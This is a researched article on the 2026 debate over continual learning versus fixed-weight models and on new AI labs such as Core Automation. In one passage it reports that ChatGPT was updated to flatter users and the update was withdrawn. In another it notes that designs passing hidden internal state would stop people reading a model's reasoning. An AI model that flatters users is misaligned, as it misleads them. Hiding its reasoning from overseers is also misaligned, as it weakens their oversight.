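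Other researchers see more transfer between skills than Tworek does. Bob McGrew told Sequoia Capital that training a model on maths also makes it better at legal reasoning. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, was surprised at how well training on maths and code generalises, according to Redpoint's notes to another episode of Effron's podcast, *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning* (2026). But legal reasoning and maths both depend on following an argument step by step, so Tworek's surgeon example would be a harder test of transfer.

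His remaining concern was that training is "fundamentally fragile". Developers have to work hard to keep a training run on course, and without that effort it "explodes" and the model is useless. He observed that people rarely start talking gibberish because they have learned something new. This fragility matters more for a model that learns in use, because engineers can watch a training run and return to a saved copy when something breaks, but a model that learned from millions of conversations would need similar care all the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said that a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

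### His estimate of 2029

Eighteen months before the January interviews, Tworek was certain that "scaling RL to the max equals AGI", according to Stellar Moments' summary of the Core Memory episode. The Decoder also reports that he had expected RL to lead directly to AGI, but had come to think that continual learning and multimodal perception (taking in images and sound as well as text) were also necessary. Redpoint's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher On Why He Left, His Honest AGI Timeline* (2026), the notes to the Effron interview, calls the need for continual learning an "updated belief".

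The 2029 date for AGI comes from Tworek's Core Memory interview, which two sources paraphrase differently. The Decoder writes that he thought AGI would likely arrive by 2029, while Stellar Moments gives a range of 2026 to 2029. Stellar Moments also reports him saying that people who predict AGI within two years are extrapolating from a curve that is about to flatten. That is hard to reconcile with a range beginning in 2026, so "likely by 2029" is the safer reading. Stellar Moments' summary of the Effron interview gives no year, though the episode has a segment on AGI timelines.

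This timeline is short for someone who thinks an essential part is missing, so he must have expected somebody to solve continual learning within about three years. He also accepted that the answer depends on how AGI is defined. He said that today's coding models would have looked like AGI to someone ten years ago, and that a model that proves new theorems already meets some people's standard.

### Learning from text and learning in the weights

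Suppose an accountant tells a model that her firm records refunds as negative sales. The model handles the next invoice correctly because the transformer's attention layers draw on her instruction, which is still in the text being processed. This is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, so if she opens a new conversation without the instruction, the model will treat refunds as it did before. A developer can have the model save notes in a file and read them at the start of each job, but the lesson is still stored as text rather than in the weights.

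The alternative is to change the weights so that the model treats refunds her way without a reminder. Training usually does this with a gradient update:

w_new = w − η × dL/dw

Here w is a weight, L is the model's error, and dL/dw is how fast the error rises as the weight increases. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of the step. If raising the weight would increase the error, the update lowers the weight.

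Updating a model for one task can undo what it learned for another. For example, a model might have a single weight, w, which multiplies its input. In task A, an input of 1 should give 2, so the right weight is 2. In task B, an input of 2 should also give 2, so the right weight is 1. The error is the squared difference between the output and the target. For task B, this is (2w − 2)², which has a slope of 8(w − 1). The table shows what happens when a model that has learned task A is trained on task B alone, with η at 0.1.

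| | Weight | Error on task A | Error on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| After one update | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| After two updates | 1.04 | 0.92 | 0.006 |

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One weight can't solve both tasks, but a larger model can forget even when it could solve both. Suppose the model adds a second weight, b, to the result. Setting w to 0 and b to 2 would solve both tasks. But suppose the model starts at w = 2 and b = 0, which solves task A. Training on B in small steps then moves it to near w = 1.2 and b = −0.4, which solves B but leaves an error of 1.44 on A, worse than with one weight. This happens because each update follows the slope of the error on B, which contains no information about A.

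Mixing old examples with new ones, as ordinary training does by shuffling its data, largely prevents this. But a model that has learned from trillions of words can't review them all after every conversation. Learning from each customer also creates a commercial problem, because the accountant's rule would be wrong for other firms. Each customer might need different weights, and a service with a billion users can't easily keep a billion versions of a model. Vinyals told Effron that memory resembling a file system is more practical than memory in the weights for a model that serves so many people.

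### Pachocki's reply

Effron asked Pachocki about the new labs and former OpenAI researchers pursuing continual learning. In The Transcript Desk's edited version, Pachocki says he is "a little confused" by the movement, because the ability to learn in context is what made GPT models exciting from the start. In 2020, GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions on one trivia test with no examples in its prompt and 71.2% with several, without any change to its weights.

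OpenAI's chief scientist calls continual learning "the key" in the edited transcript and "really the thing that we're building" in the rougher one Chiang published in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*. In both versions, he accepted Tworek's goal and denied that OpenAI was ignoring it.

In Pachocki's view, RL teaches models to learn in context more efficiently. For example, a model repairing a program succeeds more often when it reads the error message and tries a different fix than when it repeats the one that just failed, so RL strengthens the first habit. Training in the lab changes the model's weights and gives it a general habit of using recent experience. The model can then apply that habit to a program it has never seen, without further changes to its weights.

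This answers Tworek's claim that a model has no good way to respond to failure, at least while the failure is still in the model's context, but it doesn't explain how the model would keep what it learned. An agent that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token context in five days, and would then have to summarise its experience or save it in files. Summaries and files can hold the accountant's rule, which fits in a sentence, but they may not capture a radiologist's ability to spot a faint shadow or an editor's sense of when a paragraph is too long, because people with such skills can't write them down completely.

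Effron also asked whether scaling pre-training and RL was the single best path. Pachocki replied that this was how OpenAI had made the most progress so far, that many improvements would come from scale, and that there were "certainly more ideas and steps to take". His answer does not rule out adopting a method for updating a model's weights while it is in use, if somebody finds a good one.

McGrew went further in 2025. He named three ideas behind progress towards more intelligent machines: transformer-based language models, scaled-up pre-training, and reasoning, with the ability to handle images and other media growing alongside them. He expected people looking back from 2035 to find no other idea as fundamental. He didn't think the remaining work would be easy. He thought he was right, but said "I kind of hope I'm wrong" because that would be more fun.

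### What each of them predicts

If Tworek is right, models with fixed weights will keep getting better at what labs train them to do but will stall on unfamiliar problems that require them to learn from repeated failure. Pachocki expected in-context learning to improve a great deal. In April he also thought that models able to work alone for a couple of days weren't far off. OpenAI was aiming for a system as capable as a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki distinguished the two by how long they could work unaided and how specific their instructions had to be. An intern could test a particular idea for improving a model, while a full researcher could act on an instruction as broad as "go solve alignment".

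An automated researcher with fixed weights would be strong evidence against Tworek's view, especially if it could carry on a project for a year. McGrew would be wrong if a model that changed its weights in use far outperformed the others. The same result wouldn't clearly refute Pachocki, who could say OpenAI had been working towards it, so his position is harder to test than the other two.

### Experiments that change the weights

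*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method for adding new knowledge to a model by training it on text it writes itself. The model read a passage, wrote statements that followed from it, and trained on them. It then had to answer questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to favour the kinds of statements that led to better answers.

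Training on the passage itself raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights only from 32.7% to 33.5%. SEAL raised it to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% the model reached with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. So a model can learn to teach itself, but this model gradually did worse on earlier passages as it trained on new ones. Testing each set of notes also took 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow when RL has to test thousands.

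*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to reduce the forgetting. The researchers gave a model a large bank of memory slots, of which it uses only a few for any given word. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on general-knowledge questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the new facts and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The model learned the new facts equally well with all three methods.

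That is a great improvement, though losing 11% after one batch of facts is still a lot. If every batch caused the same proportional loss, the model would keep about 31% of its original score after ten batches. Jessy Lin now works on a commercial version of the problem at the start-up Engram. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she says the aim is a model that understands a team's documents and feedback as an employee would, without rereading the files each time.

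In Google's Nested Learning, some layers of a network update often and adapt to new material, while others update rarely and preserve core knowledge, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nested Learning*. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, based the approach on human memory. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has called it a possible paradigm shift.

The published results are more modest. Behrouz and his colleagues built a model called Hope on this principle, and a version with 1.3 billion weights averaged about 57% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with about 52% for a transformer of the same size. Titans, an earlier Google design with its own kind of memory, scored almost the same as Hope. These averages measure general ability after a single round of training, so they don't show whether a model could learn for months without forgetting.

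Rich Sutton, one of the founders of RL, is more confident. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backprop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The main published evidence for that method concerns a different failure. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network a long series of image-sorting tasks. With ordinary training, its accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, as if it were losing the ability to learn. Continual backprop prevented this by regularly resetting a few little-used parts of the network. A model that learns for years would need to avoid both failures, and a method that prevents one doesn't necessarily prevent the other.

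All these experiments used models far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Tworek has said that continual learning may need research at large scale, so he could see the experiments as early signs that he is right. Pachocki could reply that OpenAI's models with fixed weights improved much more over the same period.

### Long texts and long tasks

Pachocki's approach works only if models can use what is in their context, and in 2025 they often couldn't. Modarressi and colleagues tested this in *NoLiMa* (2025) by hiding a fact in a long text and asking a question that shared almost no words with that fact. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o got 99.3% right with short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, where most of the other models scored less than half of their short-text results.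 These models are now old, but the result shows that a model that accepts a long text can't necessarily use everything in it.

Another experiment from that year comes very close to what Tworek described. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up numbers and adding them to a running total over many steps. Ordinary language models became more likely to make mistakes once their text contained earlier ones, and larger models had the same problem. Reasoning models, which Tworek had helped invent, largely avoided it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than a thousand steps in one go.

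The Decoder supports his argument with Apple's research on a "reasoning collapse". That study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on increasingly difficult versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Beyond a certain difficulty, the models' accuracy fell to zero, and they began to think less even though they had room to think more. But critics pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that writing out every move of a large Tower of Hanoi could exceed the models' output limit. The study is weak support for the claim that models can't get past an obstacle.

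Results on realistic work favour Pachocki. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about 50 minutes. It found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By late 2026 models often finished tasks that would take such a person a day or more. A day of programming includes many failed tests and wrong guesses, so a model that could not recover from its first mistake would rarely finish.

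### The mathematics of 2026

The hardest evidence for Tworek to explain came from his former employer. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century.

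In October OpenAI's AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems computers can solve approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November another OpenAI proof settled how fast computers can multiply very large matrices.

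Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades, so nobody can have trained the models on the answers. Pachocki had described a smaller example in April. A group of mathematicians had released unpublished problems from their own research, with a week to solve them, and a model that OpenAI was still training solved some. One was from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he said that in about an hour the model had produced ideas he would have been proud to have in a week or two.

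Tworek's statement that models become hopeless when they fail therefore no longer describes their work in mathematics well. But a large group of agents can succeed without any of them learning from failure. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a problem and learns nothing from the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1999/2000)^10,000, or about 99.3%. A proof checker can then find a correct answer among the attempts.

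Luck on that scale can't fully explain Navier–Stokes, because a long proof depends on many intermediate results and an agent working alone would have had to find all of them. The agents much more likely built on each other's partial results and gave up approaches that had failed. If their weights stayed fixed, as weights normally do in use, they passed all of this on as text, which is how Pachocki expects models to learn.

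The origin of the method is disputed, which affects how much the agents had to discover. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if Buckmaster is right, the agents had to turn an approach into a complete proof. The dispute doesn't involve the Erdős conjecture or the Unique Games Conjecture.

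Tworek's remark that models get good at what labs train them to do is a better defence. Labs have put enormous effort into training models for mathematics, where a computer can check every step. Computers can't check a novel or a business plan in the same way, and 10,000 agents can't wait ten years to find out which of their business plans was best. Pachocki argues that the difference is smaller than it looks, because even when a problem is well defined, it may be unclear what to do on the first day if the solution takes a year. He thinks models have to learn to judge partial progress in either case. The Navier–Stokes work is good evidence that they can do this in mathematics.

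The results also don't show whether the agents became better mathematicians. A human team that had solved such a problem would bring new skills to the next one. A new copy of the model starts with the same weights as before unless OpenAI trains it on the work, though OpenAI could also give it the notes.

Researchers could test this by giving three copies of a model the same 50 related problems in sequence. One copy would start afresh on each problem, another would keep notes, and the third would update its weights after every problem. All three would then be tested on new problems of the same kind, some of the earliest problems again, and unrelated abilities. If the copy with notes did as well as the one with changing weights, Pachocki's approach would be enough for that kind of work. If it fell further behind as the series went on, Tworek would have strong evidence that text can't hold everything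 a model needs to learn. The same design would suit video games, which Tworek has suggested as a training ground because an agent must act and live with the consequences.

### Why Tworek wants to replace the transformer

Tworek told Core Memory that he wanted to pursue two lines of research, continual learning and a new architecture. "If no one else does it, I will roll up my sleeves and try," he said, according to Stellar Moments. He founded Core Automation later in 2026. His main objection in the summary is that a transformer takes a fixed number of steps for each token. A model with 80 layers uses all 80 to produce the word "the" and has only those 80 to produce a digit that depends on a difficult calculation. Tworek wanted a system that could use more computation on the harder parts.

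Reasoning models already do this indirectly. If an 80-layer model writes 1,000 tokens of working before it answers, it runs through 80,000 layers in sequence. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. So a transformer's fixed number of layers doesn't firmly limit what it can work out.

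Written reasoning may still be inefficient. At each step, only the token the model has chosen goes from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is at most about 17 bits of information, while the layers work with thousands of numbers at a time. Later steps can look up some of the earlier calculations, but only at the same depth or deeper in the network. A design that could pass its full internal state back to the start might reach the same answer with much less computation. The looped transformers already on the market are a step in that direction. Such a design would be worse for safety, though. Pachocki values written reasoning because people can read it to find out what a model is trying to do, and they couldn't read thousands of numbers in the same way.

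Tworek's two aims are also more separate than they seem. SEAL changed the weights of a standard transformer, and catastrophic forgetting can affect any network that learns by gradient updates, including the one-weight model above. A new architecture might forget less, as Nested Learning is meant to, but spending more steps on a hard problem would not by itself make a model remember the solution the next day.

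Other prominent researchers have doubts about current models, but not always for Tworek's reasons. Yann LeCun told Effron in May that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence because they can't plan or predict the consequences of their actions. The mathematics that language models did in 2026 makes the claim about planning hard to accept, at least outside the physical world. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the transformer and later worked at OpenAI, discussed with Effron whether something else might replace it, though he also uses OpenAI's Codex enthusiastically every day. McGrew expected labs to keep improving architectures so that models could run more cheaply and handle longer texts, but he didn't think any of these changes would be as important as the transformer.

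Tworek's practical difficulty is that a better architecture could look worse for a long time. In an invented example, a transformer's error falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in compute, while a new design's error starts 20% higher but falls by 15% each time. After a thousandfold increase, the new design's error is still slightly higher, but after a ten-thousandfold increase it is about 5% lower. A researcher who could run only the thousandfold test would report that the transformer was better.

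## Core Automation and the other new labs, January to December 2026

In late January, within weeks of Tworek leaving OpenAI, The Information's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher's Startup Targets Up to $1 Billion in Funding* reported that he was looking for investors in a company that would develop a new type of AI. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, citing that report, names the company as Core Automation and gives the funding target as $500 million to $1 billion.

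Tworek had no company to promote when he left OpenAI. By the time the Unsupervised Learning episode came out on 29 January, his argument that today's models can't learn from experience was also an argument for investing in him. But according to the Financial Times's sources, he had already asked OpenAI for chips and staff to work on the same problem, so he didn't adopt the view to raise money.

### What Core Automation wants to build

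Core Automation launched publicly in April. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company wants to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pre-training and RL, and architectures that scale better than the transformer. It also wants to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", with small teams and AI agents doing work that used to take a whole organisation.

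Tworek hopes to build models that learn continuously and need 100 times less data than today's. If a current model trains on 20 trillion words, his would need 200 billion. Flapping Airplanes, another new lab, estimates that current models need 100,000 to a million times more data than people do. By that estimate, a model as efficient as a person would need only 20 million to 200 million words. Tworek's target is modest by comparison, but a hundredfold saving would still be a huge advance. It would also help with continual learning, because a model that needs thousands of examples of each new thing can't learn much from one day's work.

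*Core Automation*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, explains how the automated lab should work. A researcher gives the agents a repetitive job, such as reviewing papers, setting up an experiment or finding a bug. People then review what went well and badly, and use those lessons to build the next version of the agents. Delegating these jobs leaves researchers more time for new hypotheses and decisions about architecture.

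Many other companies are trying to automate AI research. Sacra's examples include Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses AI to improve algorithms and already runs in Google's infrastructure, and Sakana AI, a small lab that has published peer-reviewed work on AI-generated research. OpenAI wants a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Core Automation's bet on new learning algorithms is unusual, but its bet on agents is close to what the frontier labs are doing.

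Tworek's plan to use agents also puts him closer to Jakub Pachocki than their reported quarrel suggests. Both his plan and Pachocki's case for putting the next model first rely on better models to speed up research. Tworek's agents have to run on existing kinds of model until he invents a replacement. If those models are good enough to help find a new learning algorithm, the labs that improved them have contributed to the research he accused them of neglecting.

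The Decoder's report on the launch also quotes Tworek as saying that deep learning research "is done", even though the company was founded to do more of it. He may have meant that the current approach has no big discoveries left, but he has said elsewhere that current architectures can still improve.

The company's more distant plans include "self-replicating factories", biological machines and making other planets habitable. These say little about the research.

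### The money so far

Core Automation's first round was far below the January target. Sacra puts it at $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, with Nvidia, Spark Capital and Accel among the investors. These figures come from unnamed reports, and neither the company nor the investors appear to have confirmed them.

By May the company was in early talks to raise another $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion, according to Sacra. The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise* also reported that the valuation had quadrupled within weeks. If both valuations include the new money, the first investors got 10% of the company for $100 million, and the next ones would get 12.5% for $500 million.

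In August, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission showed that Core Automation was seeking up to $500 million, Axios reported. The company does not appear to have announced a completed round by early December, so the $100 million is a safer figure for what it has to spend than any of the larger ones.

No product or published discovery explains the jump in valuation. Investors were probably paying for Tworek's record and his recruits, who Axios says include significant talent from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It was also an easy time to raise money. In the same weeks, the Chinese lab DeepSeek was planning a round of up to $7.35 billion, and its founder intended to put up as much as 40% of it himself.

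### The August interview

Tworek gave a longer account of his plans in an August interview. He reportedly said there had been only three or four serious attempts to replace the architecture in his seven years at OpenAI, that experiments that used to take a month now took a day, and that people would stop mattering in AI research in about two years. These are paraphrases, and his exact wording may have been more careful.

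The number of attempts, roughly one every two years, is useful evidence because Tworek was senior enough to know about most of them. Suppose a design better than the transformer exists and each serious attempt has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance that four attempts all fail is then 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so OpenAI's failure to replace the transformer would be weak evidence that nobody could. The calculation leaves out attempts at other companies, such as the hybrid models from MiniMax and Alibaba. It also depends heavily on what Tworek counts as serious, since a researcher might use the word for a small experiment that failed after three weeks.

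The speed-up from a month to a day would let a team try about 30 ideas in the time one used to take. Tworek said in the same interview that the code for a new architecture was very hard to write. If an engineer used to need four weeks to write and debug the code for a test that ran overnight, agents could plausibly cut the total to a day or two. But a test that runs for two weeks on thousands of chips would still take at least two weeks, however quickly the code was written. The gain is therefore largest for small experiments, which Tworek has said can give misleading results.

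A team that tries 30 times as many ideas will also find more that deserve a large test. Tworek had to persuade his superiors at OpenAI to pay for such tests, whereas at Core Automation he can approve them himself but has to find the money.

His forecast about human researchers points to August 2028, five months after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher. Tworek and OpenAI therefore expect much the same thing at about the same time, although they disagree about what kind of model will do it. The forecast also suits his company, because investors have more reason to back a small lab over OpenAI if they think agents will soon do the research than if they think it will always need hundreds of brilliant people. But if the frontier labs automate their research first, with far more chips for their agents to use, a small lab could lose its advantage before it has a model to sell.

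### A contest for faster code

As of early December 2026, Core Automation doesn't appear to have published a paper, model or test result on continual learning or new architectures. This is weak evidence of failure, because the company had launched publicly only eight months earlier and OpenAI's reasoning work took three years to become a product. But without published results, outsiders can't yet judge whether Tworek's ideas are better than the ones OpenAI preferred.

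The company's most visible technical activity has been a programming contest with GPU Mode, a community of people who write software for AI chips. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp describes entering it and finishing 12th. Contestants had to write fast GPU code for QR decomposition, which splits a matrix (a grid of numbers) into two simpler ones that multiply to give the original. The usual method works through the columns one at a time, which makes poor use of a chip designed to do thousands of calculations at once. A "blocked" version handles several columns together, so less of the work has to happen in sequence.

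sankalp used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and ended up with code 232 times as fast as the contest's baseline. The problem suits an AI agent because a computer can check the answer and time the program within moments. The agent changes the code, tests it, keeps the change if the program is faster and still correct, and tries again. sankalp also had to introduce more varied ideas to get the search out of local maxima, the kind of trap in which Tworek thinks the AI industry is stuck.

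The contest is good evidence that agents can do some research work, but writing faster code for a known calculation is much easier than finding a new way of learning. An agent can't find out in a few seconds whether a learning algorithm will still work in a model a thousand times larger. Some experimental training methods use QR decomposition, so the choice of problem may hint at what Core Automation is working on, though QR decomposition is also a standard exercise in numerical computing.

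### Was there almost nowhere to go?

Tworek said in January that researchers outside the mainstream had "almost nowhere" to work. He named John Carmack, Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun as exceptions. By December there were many more, most of them neolabs, which are newer and smaller research companies whose founders usually come from the frontier labs.

Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index to build models that learn from far less data. The Decoder reports that the company is considering new loss functions (the formulas that measure a model's error during training) and may replace gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights. Even the 2025 experiments on continual learning relied on gradient descent, so Flapping Airplanes is at least as radical as Core Automation. It is focusing on research for now and has only loose ideas about uses in robotics, retail and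 science.

Adaption Labs, founded by Sara Hooker and Sudip Roy, who both used to work at the AI company Cohere, raised $50 million for models that adapt cheaply to new tasks. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence plans to release no product until it has built a safe superintelligence, and has revealed almost nothing about its methods. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working on world models. Carmack's Keen Technologies has trained RL agents to play Atari games, in some cases using a robot that views the screen through a camera and moves a real joystick.

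In November, Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin raised $110 million from investors including Menlo and Nvidia for Noeri, a lab working on self-improving AI (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a news digest, cited the Financial Times in reporting that Jeff Dean, until recently Google's chief scientist, had raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI.

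The table compares these sums with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI committed to compute for 2026, or about $137 million a day. The figure for Keen dates from 2022 and the one for Safe Superintelligence from 2025, and either company may have raised more since.

| Lab | Main idea | Known funding | OpenAI would spend this on compute in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies | RL agents that learn from games | $20 million | 4 hours |
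| Adaption Labs | Models that adapt cheaply | $50 million | 9 hours |
| Core Automation | New learning algorithms and architectures | $100 million | 18 hours |
| Noeri | Self-improving AI | $110 million | 19 hours |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from far less data | $180 million | 1.3 days |
| AMI Labs | World models | about $1 billion | 7 days |
| Discovery Loop | AI for science | $1.2 billion | 9 days |
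| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | $3 billion | 22 days |

The eight labs have raised about $5.7 billion in total, which would cover OpenAI's compute for six weeks. They also have to pay salaries from that money and make it last for years.

Still, the table overstates the neolabs' disadvantage in resources for research. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that big labs use much of their compute to serve customers and much of their research effort on product features, so the gap in what remains for research is smaller than the gap in totals. He also doubted that a lab needs the largest possible scale to prove a new idea. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion went to research and development, and 2% of that half went to replacing the transformer, OpenAI would be spending $500 million a year on the problem, as much as Core Automation hoped to raise in August. Nobody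 outside OpenAI knows the real percentage, but if it is close to zero, as the Financial Times's sources implied, a neolab could easily spend more on an unusual idea than OpenAI does.

A neolab can also afford some fairly large tests. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, using 5,000 GPUs for a month costs about $7.2 million. Core Automation could run almost seven such tests with half of its $100 million, but it could not pay for a training run close to the size of OpenAI's reported $500 million run for Orion. So a neolab could probably find out whether a new architecture deserves a full-size test, but it would need much more money or a large partner to run one.

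In early December, AIAIAI.FYI, citing The Information, reported that chip rental prices were falling as server sellers got rid of unsold stock. Amit Jain, who runs the video AI company Luma, called the drop a "welcome correction" for neolabs. At $1.50 an hour, Core Automation could run nine of those month-long tests for the same $50 million.

Tworek's "almost nowhere" was therefore too pessimistic about where a well-known researcher could go, and investors made it more so during 2026. It is more accurate for other researchers. Discovery Loop has hired 43 people, less than a tenth of OpenAI's research staff. And researchers who join a neolab can't necessarily pursue their own ideas. Someone with a promising new architecture might find that Flapping Airplanes is working on data efficiency and AMI Labs on world models, and that neither has chips to spare.

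### The departures from Thinking Machines

The neolab Thinking Machines had trouble keeping its staff in the same month that Tworek left OpenAI. On 14 January its chief executive, Mira Murati, announced that her co-founder and technology chief, Barret Zoph, was leaving. OpenAI said the same day that it had rehired him, along with another co-founder, Luke Metz, and the researcher Sam Schoenholz. Andrew Tulloch, also a co-founder, had gone to Meta the previous October, so Thinking Machines had lost three founders within a year of its launch.

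Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion in its first round, 20 times as much as Core Automation, at a valuation of $12 billion. It still couldn't keep its technology chief, so money alone won't solve the problem of keeping staff. OpenAI could offer these three more chips, colleagues they already knew, and a product that hundreds of millions of people used. Some of these attractions, which Tworek gave up when he left in January, drew them back the same month.

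By November a third of the team had left, some for Meta, according to Nikita Statsenko's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* ("Start-up of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati prepares to raise $5 billion"). Departures hurt a small lab more than a large one. OpenAI could lose Tworek and still have hundreds of people who knew how to train a reasoning model, but a team of 40 may lose the only person anywhere who understands a new training method.

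Yet investors hadn't given up on Thinking Machines. The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports* said in September that the company was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money. Nvidia would supply about half. The lab was also still doing somewhat unusual research, such as its looped transformer in November. But The Information had reported a year earlier that the company planned to raise up to $5 billion, and in November 2026 it was still preparing a round of that size.

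Nvidia's role as an investor could influence which ideas these labs test. It has also backed Core Automation and Noeri, and Sacra notes that it often invests in start-ups that are likely to buy its chips. Nvidia would benefit from a new learning method that needs enormous numbers of GPUs. A method that needs 100 times less data might reduce demand for chips, or increase it by making AI useful for many more jobs.

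Core Automation has so far benefited from researchers' willingness to change labs, recruiting from DeepMind and Anthropic. Those recruits could also leave if its next funding round falls through or a frontier lab takes continual learning more seriously. Automation might make the company less dependent on a large staff. But until its agents can choose good research directions by themselves, losing two or three of the people who do could set it back more than losing a much larger group would set back OpenAI.
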